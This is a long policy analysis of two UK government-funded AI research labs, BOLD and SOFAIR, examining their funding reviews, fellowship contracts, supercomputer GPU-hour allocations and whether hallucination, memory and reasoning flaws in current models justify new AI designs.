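But the review comes so early that the panel will have little research to judge. BOLD held its launch event in September and closed applications for its senior fellowships on 15 September. Edinburgh's advert for five SOFAIR researchers closed on 7 September. By late autumn, many of these people will have been in post for only a few weeks, if they have started at all. The panel can check whether the labs have credible plans, partners and managers, but not whether their ideas work.

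Nobody can reasonably expect a breakthrough by the stage-gate review, so it threatens risky research less than it might seem to. But a review so early is also less useful for limiting losses, because it could catch a badly organised lab but would probably pass a well-run one with a mistaken theory. The labs might propose safer work to impress the panel, although they won the first round with ambitious plans and would look odd if they abandoned them six months later.

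The clearest harm is to recruitment. BOLD wants up to 12 fellows who can help manage the lab and set its scientific direction. The University of Oxford's *BOLD Fellow* (2026) asks for recognised authorities in their field and offers £65,336 to £84,663 a year, but only on a 12-month contract. The Edinburgh posts are more junior, pay £41,064 to £48,822, and last 14 months.

A year is very short for research that may take several years to show whether it works. Someone who joined in the autumn might have to start looking for another job by the following spring. BOLD seems aware of the problem. ELLIS's *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026), an advert on the website of a European network of AI researchers, mentions the lab is exploring contract extensions and would welcome academics on sabbatical. It also encourages applications from researchers at frontier labs and academics who already lead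 groups. These people have the most to lose by leaving a secure job for a 12-month contract, so the offer will probably appeal more to those who have just finished a PhD or can return to a permanent post.

The universities could reduce this problem by offering longer contracts and accepting the risk that UKRI stops paying. This might be worth the cost for a few senior posts, though the universities already have to pay for 20% of the research. UKRI could also have made the first grant longer and held the review after, say, 18 months. The panel would then have had some results to look at, and the first researchers could have had contracts of two years or more. But UKRI would have had to commit more money before finding out whether the labs were any good.

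The reviews UKRI expects after about three and five years should be a better test of the research. UKRI did not say in the call whether a lab could lose money because of them.

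## How much computing power do the labs get, and what can they do with it?

UKRI promised the winning lab 2 million GPU hours a year on public supercomputers, and each of the two labs probably gets that much. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the chip on which most developers train AI models. Two million hours would keep about 228 chips running day and night for a year. That is generous for a university group, but the largest AI companies have hundreds of times as many chips.

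### The machines

The AI Research Resource consists mainly of two supercomputers. The larger is Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol has run since summer 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia "superchips", each combining an H100 GPU with an ordinary processor.

The other machine is in Cambridge. In June 2026 it was still Dawn, which has 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to the government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Its upgrade, Zenith, uses AMD chips and took its first users in August, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* (2026). Hazell's *UK Sovereign AI* (2026), an article for the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which runs Isambard-AI, puts Zenith's cost at £36 million and its power at roughly six times Dawn's. In October UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith on its main route for new users.

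The government plans to add a £750 million machine with a mix of chip types in 2030. This is separate from the new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which also has a budget of £750 million. The government aims to make the AI Research Resource at least 20 times larger by 2030.

The labs may need the 2030 machine because their research funding could run until spring 2032, while Isambard-AI's initial term ends in 2030. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, said on its podcast *Node to Node* in summer 2026 that the initial term was five years. If the new machine is late, the government will have to keep Isambard-AI running or find the labs' computing hours elsewhere.

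### How do other researchers get time?

Most users have to apply for a fixed number of hours, which depends on the application route. The hours are free but come with no money for salaries or other costs.

| Route | Intended users | GPU hours per project | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and people testing code | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
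| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger research teams | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months |
| AI open access call (closed July 2026) | Ambitious scientific projects | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |
| Fundamental AI Research Lab | The winning lab | 3 million | First 18 months |

Staff quickly check Gateway applications. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* explains that staff sort the applications into three tiers and use a partial lottery when there are not enough hours for all of them. People who have never used the machines get priority in the top tier.

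The largest route, the *AI open access call* (2026), is more demanding. Applicants had to review up to five rival proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline was disqualified. The call offered about 8 million hours of computing time and used a partial lottery among the strong applications.

The Fundamental AI Research Lab's computing hours come with the grant, so its researchers do not have to win a new competition every few months. The allocation is also unusually large. One lab gets 2 million hours for a year, the same as UKRI's indicative budget for the whole Innovator call.

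### Does each lab get 2 million hours, or do they share them?

UKRI originally promised a single lab 3 million GPU hours over the first 18 months and 2 million a year after that, which is the same annual rate. When it announced in June that there would be two labs, it did not mention GPU hours.

Each lab probably has 3 million GPU hours on Isambard, the full amount that UKRI had promised the single lab. The best evidence is BOLD's advert for fellows on the ELLIS website, which offers researchers "3M GPU hours on Isambard now". If the labs were sharing the original amount equally, BOLD would have only 1.5 million. SOFAIR's allocation is inferred, as there does not seem to be a public figure for it. UKRI could have given BOLD everything and SOFAIR nothing, but that is much less likely.

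If it is right, splitting the scheme in two did not reduce each lab's computing power, although it did reduce the later research grant. The two labs together would use 4 million hours a year, a little over 8% of what Isambard-AI can supply if every chip runs continuously.

The promise is also not entirely firm. UKRI wrote of a "guarantee" of 2 million hours a year in one part of the call, but "the equivalent of up to 2 million" in another. The second phrase applies to the five-year grant, which depends on the stage gate, so only the first 3 million hours are reasonably certain. The word "equivalent" may mean that UKRI will give the labs fewer hours on newer, faster chips. If UKRI doesn't reduce the hours, the labs will get more computing power when they move to the 2030 machine.

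### What could a lab train with 2 million hours?

One way to answer this is to count the arithmetic operations involved. The H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Real training runs waste much of that capacity, because chips have to wait for data and for one another. If a lab achieves 40% of the maximum, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

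- One GPU hour is 3,600 seconds, so it provides about 1.4 × 10^18 operations.
- Two million GPU hours provide about 2.9 × 10^24 operations.
- Twelve million GPU hours, the total over six years, provide about 1.7 × 10^25.

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter (or weight) for each token (a piece of a word) in its training data. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 240 billion tokens, would need about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, or 1,000 GPU hours. A lab could run 2,000 experiments of that size a year.

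The estimate is probably too optimistic for larger projects. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The rule of thumb gives 500,000 GPU hours for that training, but Meta reported 1.46 million. Developers have since used more data. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, and training an 8-billion-parameter model on that much data would take about 1.2 million GPU hours, even at 40% efficiency.

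The GPU-hours that developers report are a simpler guide because using them requires no assumption about efficiency. The table shows how long a lab would take to accumulate the hours used to train some well-documented models. All were trained on H100s except DeepSeek's, which used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

| Model | Reported GPU hours | Time for one lab to accumulate them |
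|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters (2024) | 1.46 million | 9 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.79 million | 17 months |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters (2024) | 7 million | 3.5 years |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters (2024) | 30.8 million | 15 years |

DeepSeek-V3 is the most encouraging example for the labs, because it was one of the best open models in the world when it came out and its final training run would have fitted within BOLD's first 3 million hours. But DeepSeek's count of hours leaves out the earlier experiments its researchers used to decide what to build, and a lab that used 93% of its hours on one model would have only 7% left for trying new ideas. By late 2026 the model would also be about two years out of date.

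The labs have far too little computing power to train the largest commercial models. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use, so there is no reliable figure for the biggest training runs of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. One lab would need more than 170 years to perform that many operations, and even the whole of Isambard-AI would need about seven. This year's largest runs are probably bigger.

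This matters less than it might seem, since the government is not paying the labs to compete with those models. To test whether a new design forgets less than a transformer, a researcher can train small versions of both and compare them. That might take a few thousand hours, and the lab could repeat it with many variations. A lab could also train mid-sized models if it chose them carefully. UK-LLM, a UCL-led project to build models for languages such as Welsh and Cornish, has already used more than half a million hours on Isambard-AI to study how much models memorise their training data, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. A lab would have enough computing time for about four projects of that size a year.

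Finding out whether a promising idea still works at a large scale is harder. Many methods beat the standard approach in small models but lose their advantage as the models grow. A lab could test an idea many times at 1 billion parameters and perhaps once a year at 8 billion, but not at the size commercial developers care about most. It would have to persuade a company to run that test, or find more computing power.

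The labs may also get less out of each hour of computing time than a company would. Engineers have spent years tuning chips and software for today's models and for backpropagation, the standard method of training them. SOFAIR wants to design different models and BOLD wants to replace backpropagation, so their first attempts may run slowly even if their ideas are more efficient. The rule of six operations per parameter is also based on backpropagation, so it may not apply to BOLD's methods.

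### How much does that leave for each researcher?

If BOLD's 12 planned fellows and 18 doctoral students shared the 2 million hours equally, each would have about 67,000 a year, enough to keep seven or eight chips running constantly. The real share will be smaller, because BOLD also includes five existing research groups.

This is still far more than most academics can get from the same machine. Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Even if the machine had been fully used all year, the average project would have had fewer than 50,000 hours. Each lab gets at least 40 times as much in a year.

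### Is the computing worth "tens of millions of pounds"?

DSIT used the phrase "tens of millions" in March, when it expected to fund one lab for six years. At 2 million hours a year, that lab would get 12 million hours. At about £1.67 each, those hours would be worth £20 million, the least that most people would mean by the phrase.

Specialist cloud companies charged roughly $2 to $3 an hour for an H100 in 2025, or about £1.50 to £2.25. At those prices, 12 million hours would cost £18 million to £27 million. Prices vary a lot with the provider and contract length, and may have changed since, but DSIT's description was reasonable for one lab. If both labs get the full amount for six years, their computing time would be worth £36 million to £54 million in total, not far below the £60 million they could receive in cash.

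The computing time probably costs the government less than the market price. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, according to Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. If every chip ran constantly for five years, that would be about 94p per chip-hour, or £11 million for one lab's 12 million hours. It is unclear how much of the £225 million covers electricity and staff, so the cost could be higher.

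Buying the chips alone would cost less than any of these figures suggest. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* reports that McIntosh-Smith put the price of one superchip at around £25,000, so 228 would cost about £5.7 million. But the lab would also need a building, cooling, fast networks, electricity and staff to run them, and the equipment limit in its first grant rules out buying servers like these anyway.

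### Will the labs have to wait?

Isambard-AI is "full all the time now", McIntosh-Smith said in the podcast, and every call for access has attracted requests for more hours than the centre can offer. This makes the labs' allocation valuable, but a project with plenty of hours may still have to wait until enough chips are free at once. The centre does not seem to have published average waiting times.

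Companies backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund also use Isambard-AI. Each can receive up to 1 million hours, and the first announcement named six start-ups that would get computing time. If all six received the maximum, their 6 million hours would equal what one lab gets in three years. The 8 million hours in this summer's open access call are on the same machine.

The government can also reschedule the labs' work to make room for other work. Under the terms of the call, all use of the AI Research Resource is subject to the government's priorities, "such as responding to national crises or enabling large-scale research for public benefit". Crises would probably be a rare reason, but research for public benefit is broad enough to cover almost any large project that ministers favour. UKRI promised to give the labs advance notice and help them to reschedule promptly.

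Other users face much the same condition. In the open access call, UKRI and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) reserve the right to pause projects for urgent national needs. The labs are guaranteed a number of hours, but they may not be able to use them when they want to. A two-week delay would do little harm to a six-year programme, but it could be a serious problem for a doctoral student with a conference deadline or a fellow on a 12-month contract.

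The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Resource Management Model* asks projects to spread their hours evenly and describes using a year's worth in one month as unfair to others. A lab using all of Isambard-AI would exhaust its annual allocation in 15 days. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in about two months. A lab that tried to do the same would need more than a third of the machine for that time, and would probably have to negotiate this with the centre in advance.

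No job can run for more than 24 hours, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Job scheduling*. Longer training runs have to save their progress and restart, which is inconvenient but normal when training large models. The limit also stops anyone from occupying the same chips for weeks while others wait. Each user can run up to 256 jobs at once, so the rules suit a lab that wants to try many small ideas.

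Researchers can avoid the normal queue by using a small pool of GPUs for debugging and exploratory work. Jobs there can use at most 16 GPUs for eight hours, and each hour counts as an hour and a half against the project's allocation.

Some research may use up the hours faster than the headline figure suggests. The centre charges each job for the GPUs, ordinary processors or memory it uses, whichever is the largest share of a node. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Accounting* gives the example of a job that needs only two GPUs but all the ordinary processor cores on a four-GPU node, and so is charged for four GPUs. This could affect BOLD's robotics work, since many physical simulations rely heavily on ordinary processors.

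A project also loses any unused hours when it ends. This could be awkward for a new lab that is still recruiting. If BOLD began in mid-June and spread its hours evenly, it would have to use about a million by mid-December, when many of its fellows and students had only just arrived. It can catch up later, but if many projects do that at once, the queues get longer for everybody.

### What have BOLD's partners committed?

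BOLD hopes to have much more computing power than the government has promised. Its advert for fellows describes the lab as "scaling toward 5,000 H100-equivalent" but gives no date. That would be almost as many chips as Isambard-AI has, and about 22 times BOLD's public allocation. Renting that much computing power for a year would cost at least £65 million at 2025 prices, more than twice what BOLD could receive from UKRI over six years.

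AMD has made the only offer with a published value. When it announced its memorandum with Oxford in August, AMD (2026) wrote that it "would explore providing" up to £5 million of computing over the 18 months after the lab's launch. The offer has no minimum, so BOLD cannot safely plan around it yet.

If AMD provided the full £5 million, the money might pay for 2.2 to 3.3 million hours on chips like the H100. That would roughly double BOLD's computing power for the period, to an average of 400 to 500 chips. This would be very useful, but it is less than a tenth of 5,000. The actual amount could differ because AMD would supply its own chips and has not explained how it would price them.

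AMD also plans to provide some of the support through "public-sector partnerships". It is not clear what these are. If they include time on Zenith, which uses AMD chips, some of the £5 million might be public computing that BOLD could have applied for anyway.

Moving between the two companies' chips should not be a major obstacle. Cambridge tells Zenith's users that code written for Nvidia chips in PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, generally runs unchanged. One remaining problem is that a common tool for launching training runs does not yet work across multiple nodes on Zenith, so users have to launch larger jobs another way.

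BOLD's other partners have been less specific. Nvidia says it looks forward to "continuing our support", but it has not named an amount. The University of Oxford also lists Era4 and Nscale, which builds AI data centres, as collaborators, but does not explain what either will contribute. Unless one of these companies makes a much larger offer, BOLD will depend mainly on Isambard-AI.

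## Do hallucination, poor memory and erratic reasoning call for a new kind of AI?

UKRI based the scheme on a scientific premise. In the call for bids, UKRI referred to the "structural limitations of current systems" and wrote that the advances needed to overcome them "will not simply emerge from scaling models". DSIT made much the same argument in *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*, and both ran together three claims that need different evidence:

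- Current AI models hallucinate, forget things and reason erratically.
- Larger models of the same kind will continue to do so.
- A new architecture (the design of the network) or a new way of learning would fix this.

The flaws are real, though companies have reduced them a lot since the announcement. It is fairly clear that making models larger is not enough to fix them. There is much less evidence that a new kind of AI would fix them, because changes to how companies train and use existing models have worked so well.

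### Hallucination

Models may hallucinate even when the user tells them not to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They trace the problem to both stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. It learns grammar well because the same patterns recur, but birthdays follow no pattern. Even if somebody's birthday appears only once in the text, or not at all, the model has still learned that sentences about birthdays contain dates, so it produces a date.

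Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors. They compare giving a valid answer with the easier task of judging whether an answer is valid, and prove that a model which is bad at judging must also be bad at answering:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid answers ÷ plausible wrong answers) − δ

The misjudgement rate is how often the model would misclassify answers if half were valid and half were errors. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. The middle term is also small for a birthday, because there are 364 wrong dates. A model with no information about the person can only guess whether a date is right, so its misjudgement rate is near 50% and its error rate is near 100%.

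A related result implies, roughly, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong at this stage, even if everything in the text is true.

Developers try to remove these errors in the second stage, post-training, but most of the tests they use to compare models reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model that is 30% sure of an answer will average 0.3 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

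In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions. The older o4-mini got more than three-quarters of them wrong but still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, because the newer model often declined to answer. They suggest telling models the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is three points, guessing improves a model's expected score only when its answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

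Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which benefits from the view that hallucination is a problem of incentives rather than a defect in its products. But anyone can check the proofs, and recent test results fit the theory fairly well.

The most useful results come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, not by the number it answered. The table converts the rates for three models, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), into shares of all questions.

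| Model (October 2026) | Right answers | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |

In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Rates among leading models therefore ranged from 4% to 59%. GPT-6 Astra, which is less capable overall than GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 50% in October, so a more capable model can guess more often.

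Measured hallucination rates depend heavily on the choice of test. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra was only 2%, after the company revised it from 4.2% on launch day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

Still, companies have made rapid progress. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in late 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, before the firm changed its questions. Argon answered slightly fewer questions correctly than its predecessor, so some of the improvement came from declining to answer more often rather than from greater knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose by four points (Artificial Analysis,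 2026).

A model can be cautious without being large. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. It probably declined to answer nearly every question, which avoids false answers but is not very useful.

So neither scaling nor a new architecture is the obvious cure for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues' analysis applies to any model, transformer or not, that learns to match the patterns in a large body of text, although a poor architecture can add further errors. A lab that replaced the transformer, or replaced backpropagation as BOLD hopes to do, would face the same pressure to guess if it kept the same training objective.

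Some researchers think hallucination can never be eliminated. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits guarantee some hallucination however large the model. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. But that proof covers any model a computer can run, so it is no reason to prefer a new design. It also counts any answer that differs from the truth as a hallucination, which seems to leave no room for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know". People want something far more useful, so the practical question is how much knowledge a model has to give up to be reliable.

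### Memory

DSIT complained of "short memory", which could mean at least two things. A model may lose track of material in its context window, or it may learn nothing lasting from its work.

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. GPT-6 Astra's is 1 million tokens, or about 1,500 pages of A4, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. That is enough for several long novels.

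Long windows take a lot of computation and memory, though. A transformer relies on attention, a step in which the model compares each token with all the earlier ones to determine which are relevant. A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, so ten times as much text needs a hundred times as many. A text of 1 million tokens needs about 500 billion comparisons in every layer that uses full attention. The model also has to store information about every earlier token while it writes. Developers use shortcuts to reduce the computation and memory needed, usually by letting the model ignore some of the text.

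A model may also fail to use information in its context window. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) summarises experiments on models from around 2023, whose accuracy fell by more than 30% when the relevant passage was in the middle of the input instead of at the beginning or end. It attributes the drop to the common method of marking each token's position, which tends to give distant tokens less weight. Attention then concentrates on the few tokens with the highest scores, which strengthens the bias.

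Tests published in the first half of 2026 show that the problem persisted in later models:

- *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most models also invented more answers about things that were not in the documents.
- In *CorpusQA* (2026), which tests analysis across large collections of documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80 at 128,000 tokens but only 51 at 1 million. It was still far ahead of the other models at that length.
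- *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on up to 1 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens alone. Models that reason step by step before answering generally held up better than those that do not.

All these models are now out of date. In October 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon scored 96.2% on GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can trace links through a network described in a long input, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). This suggests that DSIT's complaint was already becoming outdated by the autumn. It does not prove that the newest models read a thousand pages of contracts as accurately as ten, because GraphWalks is artificial and the earlier tests used different material.

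Models can also forget when the text isn't very long. *FronTalk* (2026) had models build websites over a series of requests, and found that most of them forgot earlier work. Even GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, though they handled long inputs fairly well. A bigger context window would probably not have helped much.

Developers often work around these limits with external memory. The model saves notes or documents outside the window, and software searches them and brings back the relevant parts when needed. *CorpusQA* used such systems for collections of 4 million and 10 million tokens because no ordinary model it tested could read them at once. The method is cheap and can cover a very large archive, but it fails if the search misses the right passage.

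External memory also leaves the model unchanged. An assistant with good notes can look up what a client said last month, but it does not get better at the job the way a new employee does. Developers can retrain a model on new material, but this is expensive and may damage what it learned before. The case for new research is stronger here than it is for short context windows, because a longer window does not teach the model anything permanently.

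### Erratic reasoning

DSIT's third complaint was "unpredictable reasoning". A model may solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one, or answer the same question differently the next day.

Language models' reasoning is erratic partly by design. A model gives a probability to each possible next token, and software usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. One unlucky choice early on can send the rest of an argument in the wrong direction. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the task without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. This calculation underestimates the success rate of models that check and correct their work, but it explains why a small improvement in reliability can make a large difference to long tasks.

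Training also makes models uneven. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to grade whether a model understood what somebody wanted. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes this pattern in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user is asking for. This is one commentator's opinion, though Mowshowitz adds that most feedback on the model has been negative.

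Companies usually publish average scores, which hide how much a model varies between attempts. An experiment in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper gives some idea of this variation. They put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system declined to answer if they did not. This reduced the number of wrong answers for every model, so the models did not repeat many of their errors. But it also removed some right answers, so the models were sometimes inconsistent even on questions they had answered correctly.

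More reasoning does not always help. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small model's scores rose and then fell as its reasoning got longer, and that running out of space did not cause the fall. Gemini 4 Neon, a much larger model, may show a similar effect. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), it met every requirement in 33.4% of document-reasoning tasks at high effort but only 28.0% at the next level up. The test, GDP.pdf, uses only 100 documents, so chance could explain a gap of that size.

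A score of about 33% was among the best any model had achieved on that test. It sounds worse than it is, because GDP.pdf gives credit for a task only if the answer satisfies every criterion (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A model that met each of ten criteria 90% of the time would pass only about 35% of tasks. But a lawyer or an accountant may still need to check all of an answer that is 90% right.

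Results on long tasks have improved quickly. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 complex computing tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored about 4%. Gemini 4 Argon reached 57% in September 2026, and Gemini 4 Carbon reached 64% a month later. Artificial Analysis also tests models on office projects that would take a person several weeks and involve thousands of files. By the end of September, the best model met 65% of the requirements.

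However, new versions can be worse at some tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on questions about software because it was more likely to leave out important facts. A business that relies on one version may have to retest its whole system when the next one arrives.

### How far can existing methods go?

The best evidence against UKRI's premise is what AI has done since March. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games.

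But it is unclear how much of this counts as scaling. OpenAI credits years of research and heavy investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Models can also use tools, such as running a program to do arithmetic instead of generating the answer directly. If scaling means only making the same model larger and giving it more text, UKRI was right that this is not enough, and the leading companies evidently agree, since they do so much else. The premise looks much weaker if scaling includes everything that companies now do to improve their models.

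Outsiders also cannot tell how much the companies have changed their designs. Google did not disclose Gemini 3 Pro's architecture or training methods, for example. Some of the progress that seems to result from scaling may therefore come from the kind of research UKRI wants to fund.

Training can fix a fault that seems to call for a new architecture. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three. It processes text as tokens such as "EEP" rather than individual letters, so its architecture could have seemed a reasonable explanation for the error. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model and trained to reason step by step, spells out the word and gets the right answer.

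The money and time that current methods use make a better case for the premise. Gemini 4 Neon costs $6.44 and takes about 21 minutes for an average task in Artificial Analysis' main set of tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 costs $10.04. That is expensive for a question that a hospital or council has to ask thousands of times, though it may be cheap for a day's programming. But prices fall quickly. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost, less than three months after Astra came out.

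Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 22 gigawatt-hours of electricity, estimated from Meta's GPU hours and the H100 chip's rated power of 700 watts. That is roughly what 8,000 British homes use in a year, and it excludes cooling and other equipment. This year's largest models have probably used much more.

Language models also need far more data than people do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on roughly 300,000 times as much text. The comparison is not entirely fair, because children also learn by seeing and doing, and no child knows as many facts as Qwen3. Still, people learn a language from far fewer words, and nobody has found a way to make a machine do it nearly as well. Training larger models on more text widens this gap in data.

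### Would a new design do better?

A change of architecture can remove a limit that scaling cannot. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which chose each word based on only the previous two. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way, because both end in "out of". If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only possible endings and both openings are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. More training text would not help, but a design that uses the whole sentence solves the problem.

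The question is whether a limit like that causes any of the three flaws in transformers. Researchers have proved some limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass, but a model can get round many of these by writing out intermediate steps. The theory suggests that hallucination comes from how models are trained and scored. The causes of erratic reasoning are less clear, but they include random choices and the kinds of work that graders can check.

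The evidence is strongest for memory. *MSA* (2026) describes a form of attention that selects relevant parts of a huge store of text instead of comparing every part with every other. A model using it scored only 8.8% lower on a question-answering test when the text grew from 16,000 tokens to 100 million. The

 small standard model it was based on had collapsed by the time the text reached 512,000 tokens. The result is impressive, but it covers one kind of task, in which most of the text is irrelevant and the model has to find the part that matters. It does not show that the model could reason about 100 million tokens that all mattered. MSA also modifies the transformer rather than replacing it, and a company might make this kind of improvement anyway.

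More unusual designs have yet to catch up. In November 2026 the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a "looped" transformer, which passes text through the same layers several times. It did well for its size but scored 20 on Artificial Analysis' main index, where the leading models score above 60. This isn't a fair test of the idea, because the model is small and the standard design has been developed for much longer. The two British labs will face the same difficulty when they test new designs.

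When SOFAIR or BOLD compares a new design with a transformer, it should give both the same data and computing power, and let the transformer reason step by step, use tools and decline to answer. Otherwise the lab might show that it has fixed a flaw that ordinary training would also have fixed. A new design would be more convincing if it reached the same reliability with a tenth of the data or energy, or could keep learning after release without forgetting what it already knew.

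## What does the UCL-led lab, SOFAIR, plan to do?

SOFAIR plans to design new kinds of AI model, publish them as open-source software and make them efficient enough to run on widely available hardware. The UK government wrote in June that this hardware "could include ordinary consumer computers". People can already download small models and run them on a laptop, so SOFAIR will have to improve on those models.

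### Who is involved?

David Barber, the director, also heads the UCL Centre for AI and works mainly on probabilistic models, which represent how likely different explanations or outcomes are. MIT Technology Review's *David Barber* lists a mathematics degree from Cambridge, a PhD in theoretical physics from Edinburgh, a post at the automation company UiPath, and two start-ups he co-founded, re:infer and Humanloop. UiPath, an American company, bought re:infer in 2022, and Anthropic, also American, hired Humanloop's founders and most of its staff in 2025.

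Barber has also led the Gen AI Hub, a network of university and industry researchers that EPSRC has funded since 2024. In *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible*, Niven quotes Barber as saying that the hub greatly improved the bid and that many of its members are joining SOFAIR. The lab therefore starts with people who already know each other. But its director has several other jobs, and it is unclear how much time Barber will have for this one.

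The University of Oxford names four of its researchers as leading partners. Yarin Gal works on uncertainty in machine learning, Mark van der Wilk on probabilistic models, Michael Bronstein on neural networks for geometric data, and Michael Wooldridge on systems of interacting AI agents. Mirella Lapata, who works on language processing, speaks for the University of Edinburgh. It is not clear who the Cambridge members are.

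UKRI wants the lab to combine computer science, mathematics, statistics and neuroscience. None of these six people is mainly a neuroscientist, so that expertise will presumably come from colleagues the lab has not yet announced.

### What does the lab want to build?

Oxford says the research will rethink architectures, training schemes, and the distributed systems that let many computers work on one model. SOFAIR does not intend to build on existing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular uses. *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research*, from SES, a consortium of universities in southern England, adds that the researchers want AI to be more affordable to develop as well as easier to use. Making development affordable is harder, because a model that runs on a laptop may still have needed a supercomputer to train.

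The lab's most concrete plan is to build an open-source "multimodal frontier foundation model", which it will use to test its ideas. Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text. The model probably won't be at the frontier, because the largest companies have much more computing power.

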